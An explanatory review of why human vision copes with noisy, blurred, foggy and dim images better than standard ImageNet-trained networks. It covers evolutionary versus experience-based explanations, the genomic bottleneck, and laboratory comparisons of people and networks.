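# Why human vision copes with degraded images: evolution, experience and the training of neural networks

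## Degraded images, human observers and standard networks

People recognise objects in dim light, in fog and in blurred or grainy pictures, and they lose much less accuracy under these conditions than neural networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers have proposed two broad explanations. Evolution may have built the ability into the human visual system, or people may have acquired it through practice, since everyone looks at poor images from birth onwards and the networks' training photographs include hardly any.

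In good light, a person can immediately name a dog standing in a field, and a modern network usually can too. At dusk, the colours fade and a phone photograph of the dog turns grainy. Fog makes the dog's outline hard to distinguish from the grey behind it. A cheap camera sensor working at high gain adds random specks to the image. In each case, a person can still see a dog until hardly anything is left of the image.

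Standard networks do far worse. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network that had to choose one of 1,000 labels for each photograph. It got 76% of clean photographs right. The published error rates work out at about 46% right in simulated fog and 29% under Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. Both figures are averages over five strengths, from negligible to severe. *Dirty Pixels* (Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, 2017) measured the noise of a Nexus 5 phone camera at several light levels and added it to the same kind of photograph. Inception-v4, another network trained on ordinary photographs, fell from 80.2% correct without noise to 45.5% at 3 lux, roughly the light left outdoors half an hour after sunset. Adding the blur that the phone's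 lens produces at the edge of the picture lowered this to 19.7%.

Neither group tested people, but Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) did in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They used twelve kinds of image manipulation and found people more robust than three such networks to nearly all of them. They also remark that raindrops or snowflakes hardly impair human recognition, but they based this on everyday experience and did not measure it.

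### How a standard network learns

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. They slide small filters across the grid, pass the results through more layers of filters, and output a probability for each category on a fixed list. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, describe such a network as layers of computational neurons with parameters that a training procedure adjusts.

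Training from scratch starts with random parameters. The training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled photographs and computes a loss, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A confident right answer (*p* = 0.9) gives a loss of 0.11, and a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.01) gives 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. This method, called gradient descent, takes many passes through the collection; Geirhos and colleagues made 100 or 200 passes to train their own networks. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss on the training photographs, whether or not people use it, including fine texture that a slight blur would wipe out.

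The photographs have usually come from ImageNet. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" normally means trained on the 2012 competition set, a subset of a much larger database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of this set as 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with between 732 and 1,300 photographs in each. Another 50,000 are for validation and 100,000 for testing. About 120 of the categories are dog breeds. The builders entered category names into Flickr and other image search engines, in English and several other languages, and paid online workers to check whether each picture showed the named thing. They kept a picture only if a convincing majority agreed that it did.

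The test photographs went through the same kind of search and the same checks as the training photographs. A high test score therefore shows that a network copes with new photographs of the same sort, and as Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, point out, it shows no more than that. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in symbols. Ordinary accuracy is P(*f*(*x*) = *y*), the probability that a classifier *f* gives the right label *y* to an image *x* drawn from the usual collection. They propose to measure as well the average of P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*) over a set of corruptions *c*, such as added noise or fog. When every training image is clean, the second quantity does not enter the loss at all, so whatever value it takes is a by-product. (Neither quantity is adversarial robustness, which concerns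 the worst small change that an attacker could design against one particular network.)

### Terms for measuring robustness

A *degradation* is any change that makes an image harder to recognise without changing what it shows, such as noise, blur, fog, low contrast or poor lighting. *Robustness* is how well recognition accuracy holds up on degraded images. A *standard network* is an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, with no degraded images deliberately added. An *unseen degradation* is a type of degradation that an observer or network has not encountered before.

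*Relative robustness* is accuracy on degraded images divided by the same observer's accuracy on clean ones. This adjusts for differences in accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50's relative robustness is about 0.60 (0.46/0.76) in simulated fog and about 0.38 under Gaussian noise.

Measuring robustness as the ratio of degraded to clean accuracy, rather than as the difference between them, can change the conclusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the word "relative" for a difference. They compare the rise in a network's error from clean to degraded images with the rise for AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 loses 47 percentage points of accuracy and AlexNet 45, and largely from such figures they conclude that robustness in itself had "barely changed" between the two. But AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on clean images to 11.4%, a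 ratio of 0.20, which is about half that of ResNet-50. Measured by the ratio, robustness improved considerably.

Ratios also have a weakness when accuracy is low. In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, observers chose among 16 categories, so blind guessing gives 6.25% correct, and an observer who sees nothing still has a relative robustness above zero.

*Data augmentation* means training a network on altered copies of its images as well as the originals. Each copy keeps the original's label, so one photograph of a dog can serve as many slightly different examples. Adding noise or blur is the obvious way to give a network some of the practice that people have had with degraded images.

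When an image's shape and texture suggest different objects, *shape bias* is the share of an observer's shape or texture decisions that follow the shape. If someone sees 120 images that combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and answers "cat" to 70, "elephant" to 30 and something else to 20, their shape bias is 70/100, because the other 20 answers do not count. The measure is relevant to robustness because noise and blur tend to destroy fine texture while the outline is still visible. Dodge and Karam suggest that the filters in convolutional networks may respond to textures, which would explain some of the networks' trouble with noise, but they did not test this.

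### Degradations in nature

The daily fall in light is the most regular natural cause of degraded images. Stöckl and Foster (2022), in *Night skies through animals' eyes*, put the illumination at about 10<sup>17</sup> photons per square metre per second as the sun reaches the horizon. It may be 10<sup>15</sup> on a moonlit night and about 10<sup>13</sup> on a starlit one, and can fall to 10<sup>12</sup> under cloud or leaves. Light levels vary more than a millionfold between noon and starlight, but typically only about a hundredfold within a single scene. *Colour vision in nocturnal insects* describes night as up to 100 billion times dimmer than sunshine. The two estimates probably differ because they refer to nights of different darkness.

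Dim light is also noisy, and no improvement in the eye can remove this noise. Photons arrive independently and at random, so the number a receptor catches in a given time follows a Poisson distribution. If the average count is *N*, its standard deviation is √*N*, and the signal-to-noise ratio is *N*/√*N* = √*N*. An average of 100 photons gives a ratio of 10, so the count is typically off by 10%, while an average of 10,000 gives a ratio of 100 and a typical error of 1%.

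Random variation in photon counts makes recognition harder by hiding faint edges in dim light. If a dog's back is 5% brighter than the grass behind it, a receptor receiving dim light from the grass might catch 100 photons on average, while a neighbouring receptor receiving light from the dog catches 105. The difference of 5 is hidden by its random variation of about 14. With a hundred times as much light, the average counts are 10,000 and 10,500, and the edge is clear because the difference of 500 is much larger than its random variation of about 143.

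Between sunset and starlight, light falls by a factor of about 10,000, so the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by a factor of 100 if the eye did not compensate. Eyes compensate by opening a wider aperture, collecting light for longer, or adding up the signals of neighbouring receptors. Adding up signals over space or time loses detail, starting with the finest patterns, so a dark scene is in effect also blurred. Receptors also add noise. Stöckl and Foster cite measurements in toads, whose receptors produce about 360 false signals an hour at 20°C from heat alone.

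Fog scatters light on its way to the eye, which lowers contrast more for objects farther away. Raindrops and snowflakes instead hide small parts of the scene and leave the rest unchanged. Benchmarks only approximate these effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich simulate fog with a new computer-generated cloud pattern for each photograph. Because ImageNet photographs come without distance data, this fog cannot thicken with distance as real fog does.

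Defocus spreads each point of a scene into a small disk, which grows with the distance between the object and the plane in focus. Vasiljevic and colleagues simulated this by averaging pixels over such disks. With their largest disk, 8 pixels in radius on images whose shorter side measured 384 pixels, the standard network VGG-16 had the right label among its first five guesses for 61.0% of images, against 90.9% for sharp ones. When they enlarged the same blurred images before feeding them in, the figure was 22.5%, so a single number for accuracy under blur means little without the image size. Simulated blur seems to be a fair guide to real blur, at least for comparing networks. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that models rank in much the same order on 1,000 real blurry photographs as on simulated blur.

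Even people with healthy eyes constantly experience defocus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, note that much of any scene reaches the retina degraded, because resolution is poor away from the centre of gaze and imperfect focus can blur the centre too.

Human beings and their ancestors have therefore dealt with noise, blur and low contrast for as long as they have had eyes, but not with every kind that a laboratory can make. Photon noise is proportionally worst in the dark parts of a scene, whereas the uniform noise that Geirhos and colleagues added to grey images, with the contrast cut to 30%, has the same range everywhere. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white. In cameras and files it usually comes from a corrupted bit, and nothing in a forest at night looks quite like it. Geirhos and colleagues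 grant that people encountered a number of distortions "during evolution and lifetime", but hold that many of the exact ones they used were not among them. How much that matters depends on how similar two kinds of noise have to be before experience with one helps with the other. Living people have also seen grainy photographs and bad screens, and Dodge and Karam say that earlier experience of noise and blur is one of the things that make their own comparison hard to interpret.

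### Blur and darkness in ordinary training sets

Standard networks are not trained on perfectly clean images either, but ImageNet's photographs are mostly sharp and well lit because of how they were selected. Vasiljevic and colleagues observe that people take several shots and upload the best one. The workers who checked the pictures would also have tended to reject any in which they could not make out the object. By contrast, *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) examines pictures taken by blind people, which were not selected in this way, and finds that 51.6% have quality flaws and 14.8% are so poor that the content is unrecognisable.

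Some degraded pictures still got into ImageNet. In *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, Loh and Chan (2018) counted roughly 255 low-light photographs in the 2012 training set, or 0.02%. That is about one for every four categories, so the network has no dark example of most objects. In COCO, a smaller collection with more cluttered scenes, the share is 0.23%. These counts are approximate and depend partly on what is judged to be low light, but even a tenfold error would leave dark pictures very rare in ImageNet.

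Altered colours are more common. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the mistakes that GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, made on 1,500 test photographs, and found that 13% of the misclassified pictures had a photo filter that distorted contrast or colour. The training set presumably contains filtered pictures too, since it came from the same kinds of source as the test set, but GoogLeNet still had trouble with them. Only one of the main human annotator's errors involved a filter, and Russakovsky and colleagues did not attribute that error to the filter.

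Routine training also varies the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich treat cropping and mirroring as standard augmentation and allow both in their benchmark, but discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions. Many training programs also shift the colours. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) mentions slight colour changes in the training of two early networks, one of them GoogLeNet. Enlarging a small crop softens it a little, so a network may also be trained on mildly blurred images. None of these operations adds grain to individual pixels, dims a scene to the level of dusk or covers it with fog.

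## Evolution, lifetime experience and training data as explanations

People have two advantages over a standard network, and either could explain why they are more robust to degraded images. The first is *inherited structure*, which is what evolution provides before any visual experience: the eye, the wiring, the learning rules and the timetable of development. The second is *lifetime experience*, which is everything a person has seen since birth. Two of the explanations in the literature rest mainly on inherited structure and two on experience.

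### Four explanations

According to the *natural tuning* explanation, evolution fitted vision to the degradations that occur in nature, such as dusk, fog and snow. An animal that could make out a predator in fog was more likely to survive, and its descendants inherited the eyes and brain that made this possible. Contrast gain control is a good candidate for such an adaptation. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an evolved mechanism that takes account of the average contrast nearby. Suppose a patch of an image differs from its background by 10 units of brightness, and the average difference nearby is 20. If fog cuts both figures to 30%, they become 3 and 6, but their ratio is still 0.5, so a system that responds to the ratio responds as before. Gain control helps much less against random noise, because dividing by the local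 average scales the noise and the object together.

The *general machinery* explanation is that evolution supplied mechanisms that also handle degradations our ancestors never encountered. In the same 2017 paper, Geirhos and colleagues suggest one such mechanism, in which people may see noise as a layer in front of the object, while networks treat it as part of the object's texture. A brain that sorts surfaces by depth could then see past many kinds of speckle, old or new. This is a conjecture, and they leave open whether a network would learn such a mechanism from noisy training images or would need a different architecture.

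Their main evidence for a general ability comes from eidolons, which are images distorted by displacing their parts in a controlled way. People recognised objects in eidolons much better than networks did, although hardly anyone can have practised on them. However, eidolons are meant to resemble objects seen out of the corner of the eye, and everyone has a lifetime's practice at recognising those.

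The *practice* explanation is that individuals become robust by seeing degraded images during their lives. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, present this as a hypothesis to test. If people need a great deal of visual exposure, they reason, robustness should be low in early childhood and rise with age. It should already be high in early childhood if it comes from efficient processing and suitable inductive biases, which are assumptions a learner has before seeing any data. Their example is an intuitive grasp of physics. A child who assumes that a change of lighting affects all objects in similar ways need not learn the effect again for each object.

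Finally, according to the *data* explanation, any capable learner, animal or machine, becomes robust given enough varied data. This is a claim about what is sufficient for robustness, whereas the practice explanation is a claim about how people became robust, so either can be true without the other. For example, a network might match people after training on billions of images even if people owe their robustness mostly to evolution. Huber and colleagues think that large-scale training may be sufficient for networks, but they treat it as an open question whether people need it.

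### The genomic bottleneck

One argument for inherited structure is that animals have little time to learn. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from a clever learning method. He gives the example of a system for answering questions about pictures that needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second would take about four months to collect 10 million (Zador rounds this to a year), and most of what children see comes without a label. Children might learn from unlabelled images, which are plentiful, but Zador doubts that any learning method could work fast enough to explain some animal behaviour. A colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born, and mice respond defensively to a looming shape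 without having learned to.

Evolution must pass on such abilities through the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, or at least 10<sup>14</sup> in all. Picking out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of targets would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> nucleotides of four kinds, so each carries 2 bits and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The list is about 600,000 times too long, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador states. The genome of a roundworm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can specify every connection.

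The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore contain rules for wiring it. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is a very short rule, but it can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be an advantage. A genome with room only for short rules would tend to keep those that are useful for many purposes, and he points out that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

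If he is right, the bottleneck only moderately favours general machinery over natural tuning. The genome is too small to list every connection, but it can still encode a great many specific adjustments. A setting for how strongly the eye adds up neighbouring signals in dim light, for example, might take only a few bits. The argument also doesn't settle how much of the brain's remaining detail comes from visual experience, since a genetic rule can build a circuit before the eyes open.

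Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a working model of the idea. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them, and so generated all the weights of a larger image classifier. The researchers trained the classifier briefly on images, fitted the genomic network to the resulting weights, rebuilt the classifier from it, and repeated the cycle many times. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they compressed the classifier 92-fold. The rebuilt classifier got 76% right before any further training, against 10% for guessing and 89% for a fully trained network. It then learned no faster than a network that started from random weights, so its only advantage was its higher starting accuracy.

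The compressed weights were sometimes useful for other kinds of picture. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved the compressed first layer to a network that had to read photographed house numbers, that network reached 50% correct after about 3.2 passes through the images, compared with 4.8 when the first layer was copied without compression. Moving the last two layers slowed learning, and a compressed network for handwritten digits did not help in learning to classify clothes. Compression can therefore produce early visual processing that works for other tasks, but it does not always. The tests used new subjects rather than noise or blur, and a compression factor of 92 is far below 600,000. The researchers also acknowledge that their model passes on what each generation learns to the next, which real genomes do not do.

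### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make the fullest case for training data as the explanation in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks both adjust an enormous number of connections until they fit an enormous number of examples, without discovering any underlying rule. Systems that learn this way, which they call direct fit, succeed on new examples within the range of past ones (interpolation) and fail on those outside it (extrapolation).

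They demonstrate the difference with a network of three hidden layers and about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with *x* between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions lay almost on the curve between −5 and 5 but were useless outside that range, where anyone who knew the formula could have continued the curve. The researchers then made up a different curve that followed no formula over the wider range, and trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole of it. This time the network predicted new points accurately throughout. They conclude that a learner with wide enough experience rarely needs to extrapolate.

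Hasson and colleagues use faces as their main example from vision. A network that has seen faces only from the front will do badly on profiles, but one that has seen many viewpoints, kinds of lighting and partly hidden faces can cope with new combinations of these. FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, reached 95–99% accuracy on standard tests. Applied to degraded images, the theory implies that someone who has seen slight and heavy blur will manage moderate blur, but that this experience need not help with static. Hasson and colleagues expect a "catastrophic failure" if the structure of the world changes drastically.

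Hasson and colleagues don't think data alone is enough either. The world must have a stable structure, and the learner must sample it densely and widely. The learner also needs a very large number of adjustable connections, a goal that rewards useful distinctions, and some limit on fitting accidental details. Evolution can supply several of these, and Hasson and colleagues, citing Zador, agree that no brain starts as a blank slate. They describe the retina as a circuit that evolution has largely fixed. They disagree with Zador about how much must be inherited. He holds that much of an animal's perception is innate, whereas they think it would be wasteful to build in what a young animal can learn from the world.

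Much of this depends on how good a newborn's visual experience is. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) trace the old dispute between nativists and empiricists to this question. Nativists think early experience is sparse and noisy, so a newborn needs rich innate structure to make sense of it. Empiricists think it is well structured, because an infant that moves about sees the same object from many angles in quick succession.

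Pandey and colleagues tested this on 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. The chicks could then recognise the object from eleven new ranges of viewpoint. Networks trained from random weights on 10,000 images from a simulation of each type of chamber developed similar abilities, which suggests that an environment that looks poor can contain enough information to learn from. The comparison was not quite equal, because the researchers fitted a simple classifier to labelled test images before scoring the networks, and the chicks had no such help. The study also concerns new viewpoints, and an animal that copes with these might still fail to recognise objects in fog.

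### A two-by-two design

To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would ideally vary inherited structure and experience with degraded images separately, which gives four kinds of observer. The accuracies below, for a set of degraded images, are invented.

| | No degraded experience | Degraded experience |
|---|---|---|
| **No inherited structure** | 30% | 60% |
| **Inherited structure** | 55% | 80% |

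Experience adds 30 percentage points without inherited structure (60 − 30) and 25 points with it (80 − 55), an average of 27.5. Inherited structure adds 25 points without experience (55 − 30) and 20 with it (80 − 60), an average of 22.5. If the two effects were additive, an observer with both would score 30 + 30 + 25 = 85%. The actual score is 80%, so the interaction is −5 points, meaning that each factor adds 5 points less when the other is present.

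An adult belongs in the bottom right cell and a standard network in the top left, so comparing them gives only the total difference of 50 points. That difference would be the same if experience alone gave 80% and inheritance alone 30%, in which case experience would explain all of it, or if the two figures were reversed, in which case inheritance would. Further comparisons between adults and standard networks cannot decide between these cases.

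Average effects can also mislead. Suppose that experience alone gives 35% and inheritance alone 30%, with the other two cells unchanged. Experience then adds 5 points without inherited structure and 50 with it, while inheritance adds 0 points without experience and 45 with it. The averages are again 27.5 and 22.5, but neither factor now adds much by itself, and the interaction is 80 − 35 − 30 + 30 = +45 points.

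A small interaction like the −5 in the first example means little, because it depends on the scale. Experience multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by nearly the same factor with inherited structure (about 3.3) as without it (3.5). Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so the second of two improvements often looks smaller in percentage points. An interaction of +45 points would still appear on the odds scale.

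Researchers can approximate both missing cells with real examples. For experience without inheritance, they can train a network on degraded images. For inheritance without experience, they can test infants, raise animals that never see a certain degradation, or build stages of biological vision into a network and train it on clean photographs.

### Inherited structure that needs experience

A large positive interaction is plausible, because evolution may have supplied something that works only with normal experience. According to research Zador cites, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. But every monkey and person has to learn individual faces, and Zador describes the inherited part as scaffolding for what the individual learns. Shuvaev and colleagues mention a similar case in the visual cortex, where simple rules that depend on use can produce orderly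 columns of neurons that respond to differently tilted edges.

Evolution can also set when experience has its effect. Chicks imprint on an object only during a limited period after hatching, which is why Pandey and colleagues waited a week before testing theirs. The gradual sharpening of an infant's sight may also follow an evolved timetable. If robustness depends on an inherited rule or timetable, an animal raised without degraded images could still do badly. Attributing the whole loss to experience would then be a mistake.

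"Absent" is only approximately true of the networks in the top row, because a standard convolutional network has a little inherited structure, which its designers supplied. Its design comes partly from the visual cortex, and its sliding filters let it recognise an object wherever it appears. Zador regards this design as the kind of constraint one would expect evolution to produce in an animal.

He also questions whether training a network corresponds to an individual's learning. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire in training both what an animal's ancestors acquired over millions of generations and what the animal learns for itself, so Zador suggests that one might as well call the process "supervised evolution". If a network becomes robust after training on noisy images, then exposure to noise can produce robustness, but this doesn't establish whether in humans the individual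 or the species had that exposure.

Human visual experience also differs in kind from a standard network's training data. Huber and colleagues point out that people see a continuous scene from their own moving viewpoint, and touch and hear many of the things they look at, while a standard network gets unconnected photographs. Some human robustness might come from this richer experience of *clear* images. Huber and colleagues also raise the possibility that people recombine stored memories in dreams and imagination and learn from the results. If so, people have had more practice than the number of images that reached their eyes would suggest.

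### Predictions

The table shows what to expect if each explanation were right by itself.

| Case | Natural tuning | General machinery | Practice | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults facing unseen artificial degradations** | Poor, unless the degradation resembles a natural one | Good | Poor, unless it resembles something from their own lives | Poor outside the range of their experience |
| **Infants** | Robust to natural degradations as soon as they can recognise objects | Robust to natural and artificial ones | Weak at first, improving with exposure | Weak at first, improving with the amount and variety of input |
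| **Animals raised without a given degradation** | Still robust to it if it is natural | Still robust | Weak on it | Weak on it, unless their other experience covers it |
| **Networks trained on degraded copies of images** | No firm prediction | Gains on the trained types, few on others | Large gains on the trained types | Gains on the trained types, spreading to others as variety grows |
| **Networks with built-in visual processing and clean training images** | Gains on the natural degradations that the processing evolved to handle | Gains on many types | Little gain | Little gain compared with more varied data |

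Natural tuning would be less plausible if people coped equally well with natural degradations and with artificial ones unlike anything in nature. It would also be less plausible if animals raised without fog, but with otherwise normal vision, saw poorly in it. General machinery would be less plausible if adults did well on familiar and natural degradations but failed on new ones that destroy no more of the image.

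The practice explanation would be hard to defend if infants turned out to have about the same relative robustness as adults. The test has to be done early in life, because even the youngest children that Huber and colleagues tested, who were four years old, had already seen a great many dim and blurred scenes. Animals that remained robust to a degradation they had never seen would be stronger evidence against the explanation, because the experimenter controls everything they see.

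Robust vision in infants would not refute the data explanation, which is compatible with other learners reaching the same result in another way. A large network that trained on a wide variety of degradations and still failed on new ones within that range would count against it. Its defenders could always reply that the network needed more data, so they would have to say beforehand how much should be enough.

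When people do well on a supposedly new degradation, those who credit natural tuning or practice can often find something similar in nature or daily life. For example, eidolons can be compared to what people see in the corner of the eye. Tests with unseen degradations are therefore much more informative if researchers choose a measure of similarity before they see the results.

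## People and networks tested on the same degraded images

Researchers compare adults with standard networks by giving both the same degraded images and the same choice of answers. The main experiments, from 2017 and 2018, used networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Some later models, trained on far more images, match people on similar tests.

### The laboratory procedure

Geirhos and colleagues developed a procedure for their 2017 experiments and used it again, with small changes, in 2018. They first had to deal with a mismatch in vocabulary. An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, while most people who see a German shepherd just call it a dog. The researchers therefore chose 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, car, chair, dog and knife, and sorted the matching ImageNet labels under them. Each trial took 2.2 seconds and had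 four steps:

1. A small square appeared in the centre of the screen for 300 ms, to show the observer where to look.
2. The photograph replaced it for 200 ms. It was about 6.4 cm wide, on a screen 123 cm away.
3. A mask, which is a patch of strong random noise, covered the same place for 200 ms.
4. Sixteen icons appeared for 1.5 seconds. The observer clicked on one of them, and guessed if unsure.

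The mask is meant to limit feedback in the brain. Signals travel from the eye through a series of visual areas, but later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, which may help with a difficult image. The networks in these experiments have no such feedback and process each image in a single pass. Showing the image for only 200 ms leaves people little time for a second look, and the mask disrupts the image's trace in the early visual areas before feedback can do much with it. The short display and the mask reduce feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can, but probably don't eliminate it.

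A session had 1,280 trials and lasted 47 minutes. In the noise experiment, each observer saw ten photographs per category at each of eight noise levels, in random order, and never saw the same photograph twice.

The networks processed photographs from the same pool, and the researchers converted each network's 1,000 probabilities into one of the 16 answers. The 2017 experiments used the single most probable label, while in 2018 Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category. If a network gave three dog breeds a probability of 0.15 each and one kind of cat 0.20, the first method would give "cat" and the second "dog" (0.45 against 0.20).

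### Fairness

Forced choice, brief display and masking make the tasks for people and networks more alike, but several differences remain. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on the undegraded versions. If this raised their accuracy more on clean images than on degraded ones, it made their relative robustness look worse than it was. In the earlier experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks saw only the central 224 by 224. Geirhos and colleagues strengthened the mask partway through the 2018 series. Neither of these last two differences seems large enough to matter much.

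Some features of the experiments worked against the human observers. They had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and a missed click counted as an error, although this happened in only 1.2% of trials in 2017. They also never knew how noisy the next image would be, and Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier research that found people do better when images of the same difficulty are shown in a block. But the observers had about ten minutes of practice, during which the screen highlighted the right category after a mistake, while the networks' parameters stayed fixed.

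The most serious objection is that people had seen degraded images before the experiment and the networks had not. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, call this an unfair advantage for the people in the 2017 experiments. They therefore tested each network twice, once after tuning it on clean images and once after tuning it on a set in which half the images were degraded.

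Dodge and Karam's own procedure has a different weakness. In an earlier online experiment that used it, they asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart under blur and noise, with no time limit. Each image first appeared at its most degraded. If the observer got it right, the researchers assumed that he or she would also have recognised every milder version. If not, they showed a milder version later. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds has a 10% chance of being right at the highest level of degradation, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) of at least one correct guess over five levels. The networks went through the same steps, but a network that gives the same wrong breed at every level gains nothing from repeated attempts. The procedure may therefore have inflated people's scores relative to the networks' at the milder levels.

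The online observers got 92.9% of clean images right, after the researchers excluded one who scored 8%. On degraded images, the observers did much better than three networks, and tuning the networks on noise or blur narrowed the gap without closing it. The tuning was modest, with only 25 training photographs for each breed.

In the laboratory experiment, eight people saw degraded images from easy categories, such as elephants and flamingos, for 100 ms. They recognised them far better than networks tuned on clean images. Networks tuned on degraded images came close to human performance at most levels of degradation but remained behind at the highest. Dodge and Karam took the brief display as a test of early vision alone, but a plain fixation cross followed each image instead of a noise mask, so later processing could have continued after the image had gone.

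### Noise, contrast, colour and blur

For the noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%, so that every pixel lay between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then added a random number between −*w* and *w* to each pixel. With *w* = 0.1, the noise has a range of 0.2, two-thirds of the image's range of 0.3.

| Observer | No noise | Noise (*w* = 0.1) | Relative robustness | Corrected for guessing |
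|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The correction subtracts 6.25%, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, from both accuracies before dividing, which slightly widens the gap. VGG-16 was more accurate than people on images without noise but far less accurate on noisy ones.

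The images in the "no noise" column were already grey and low in contrast, so these ratios measure the effect of noise alone. In a separate experiment with grey images at full contrast, people and VGG-16 both scored between about 91% and 94%. With those scores as the baseline, relative robustness would be about 0.8 for people and just under 0.5 for VGG-16.

Another way to compare observers is to find the noise level that lowers each to the same accuracy. People's accuracy fell to about 46% at *w* = 0.35. VGG-16 fell to that level at 0.10, GoogLeNet at 0.08 and AlexNet at 0.06, so people tolerated noise between 3.5 and 6 times as strong.

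The networks also failed by giving most of the images the same answer. At *w* = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People still spread their answers over all 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues measured this spread with the entropy of the answers, −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in category *i*. It is 4 bits when an observer uses all 16 categories equally and 0 when every answer is the same. AlexNet's entropy at this noise level cannot have been more than about 0.7 bits.

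The networks' favourite answers did not follow how common each category was in their training photographs, even though guessing the most common one might be sensible for an observer who could see nothing. The favourites also changed with the type of degradation. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image by random amounts. Dodge and Karam also found that networks' answers became concentrated on one or two dog breeds, though less so in the networks they had tuned on degraded images. Noise therefore seems to push a standard network towards a particular wrong answer as well as hiding the object.

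Low contrast separated people from networks much less clearly. At 1% contrast, the 2017 observers, AlexNet and GoogLeNet performed at chance, while VGG-16 got 17.5% right. People did better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet at low contrast but not better than VGG-16, and in 2018 they were only slightly ahead of a newer set of networks. Saving the images as JPEGs, which compresses them and leaves faint artefacts, lowered VGG-16's accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points and people's by 2.7. People's tolerance of low contrast may well come from an evolved mechanism such as contrast gain control, but it explains little of their lead over networks.

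Removing colour had little effect on either the networks or the people. The three networks' accuracy fell by 2.9 to 7.7 percentage points, and all three drops were statistically significant. The three observers' accuracy fell by 0.5, 1.3 and 3.9 points, and none of these drops was significant by the study's strict threshold. This difference in significance is weak evidence that networks and people differ, because each network processed seven times as many images as each person. The observer whose accuracy fell by 3.9 points lost more than GoogLeNet or VGG-16.

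In the 2018 tests, people's advantage over the networks was larger under blur than under low contrast. In Dodge and Karam's online experiment, human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while network accuracy fell faster under noise. This reversal suggests that people and networks depend on different information in the image, because if people were just better overall, the same distortion should have been harder for both.

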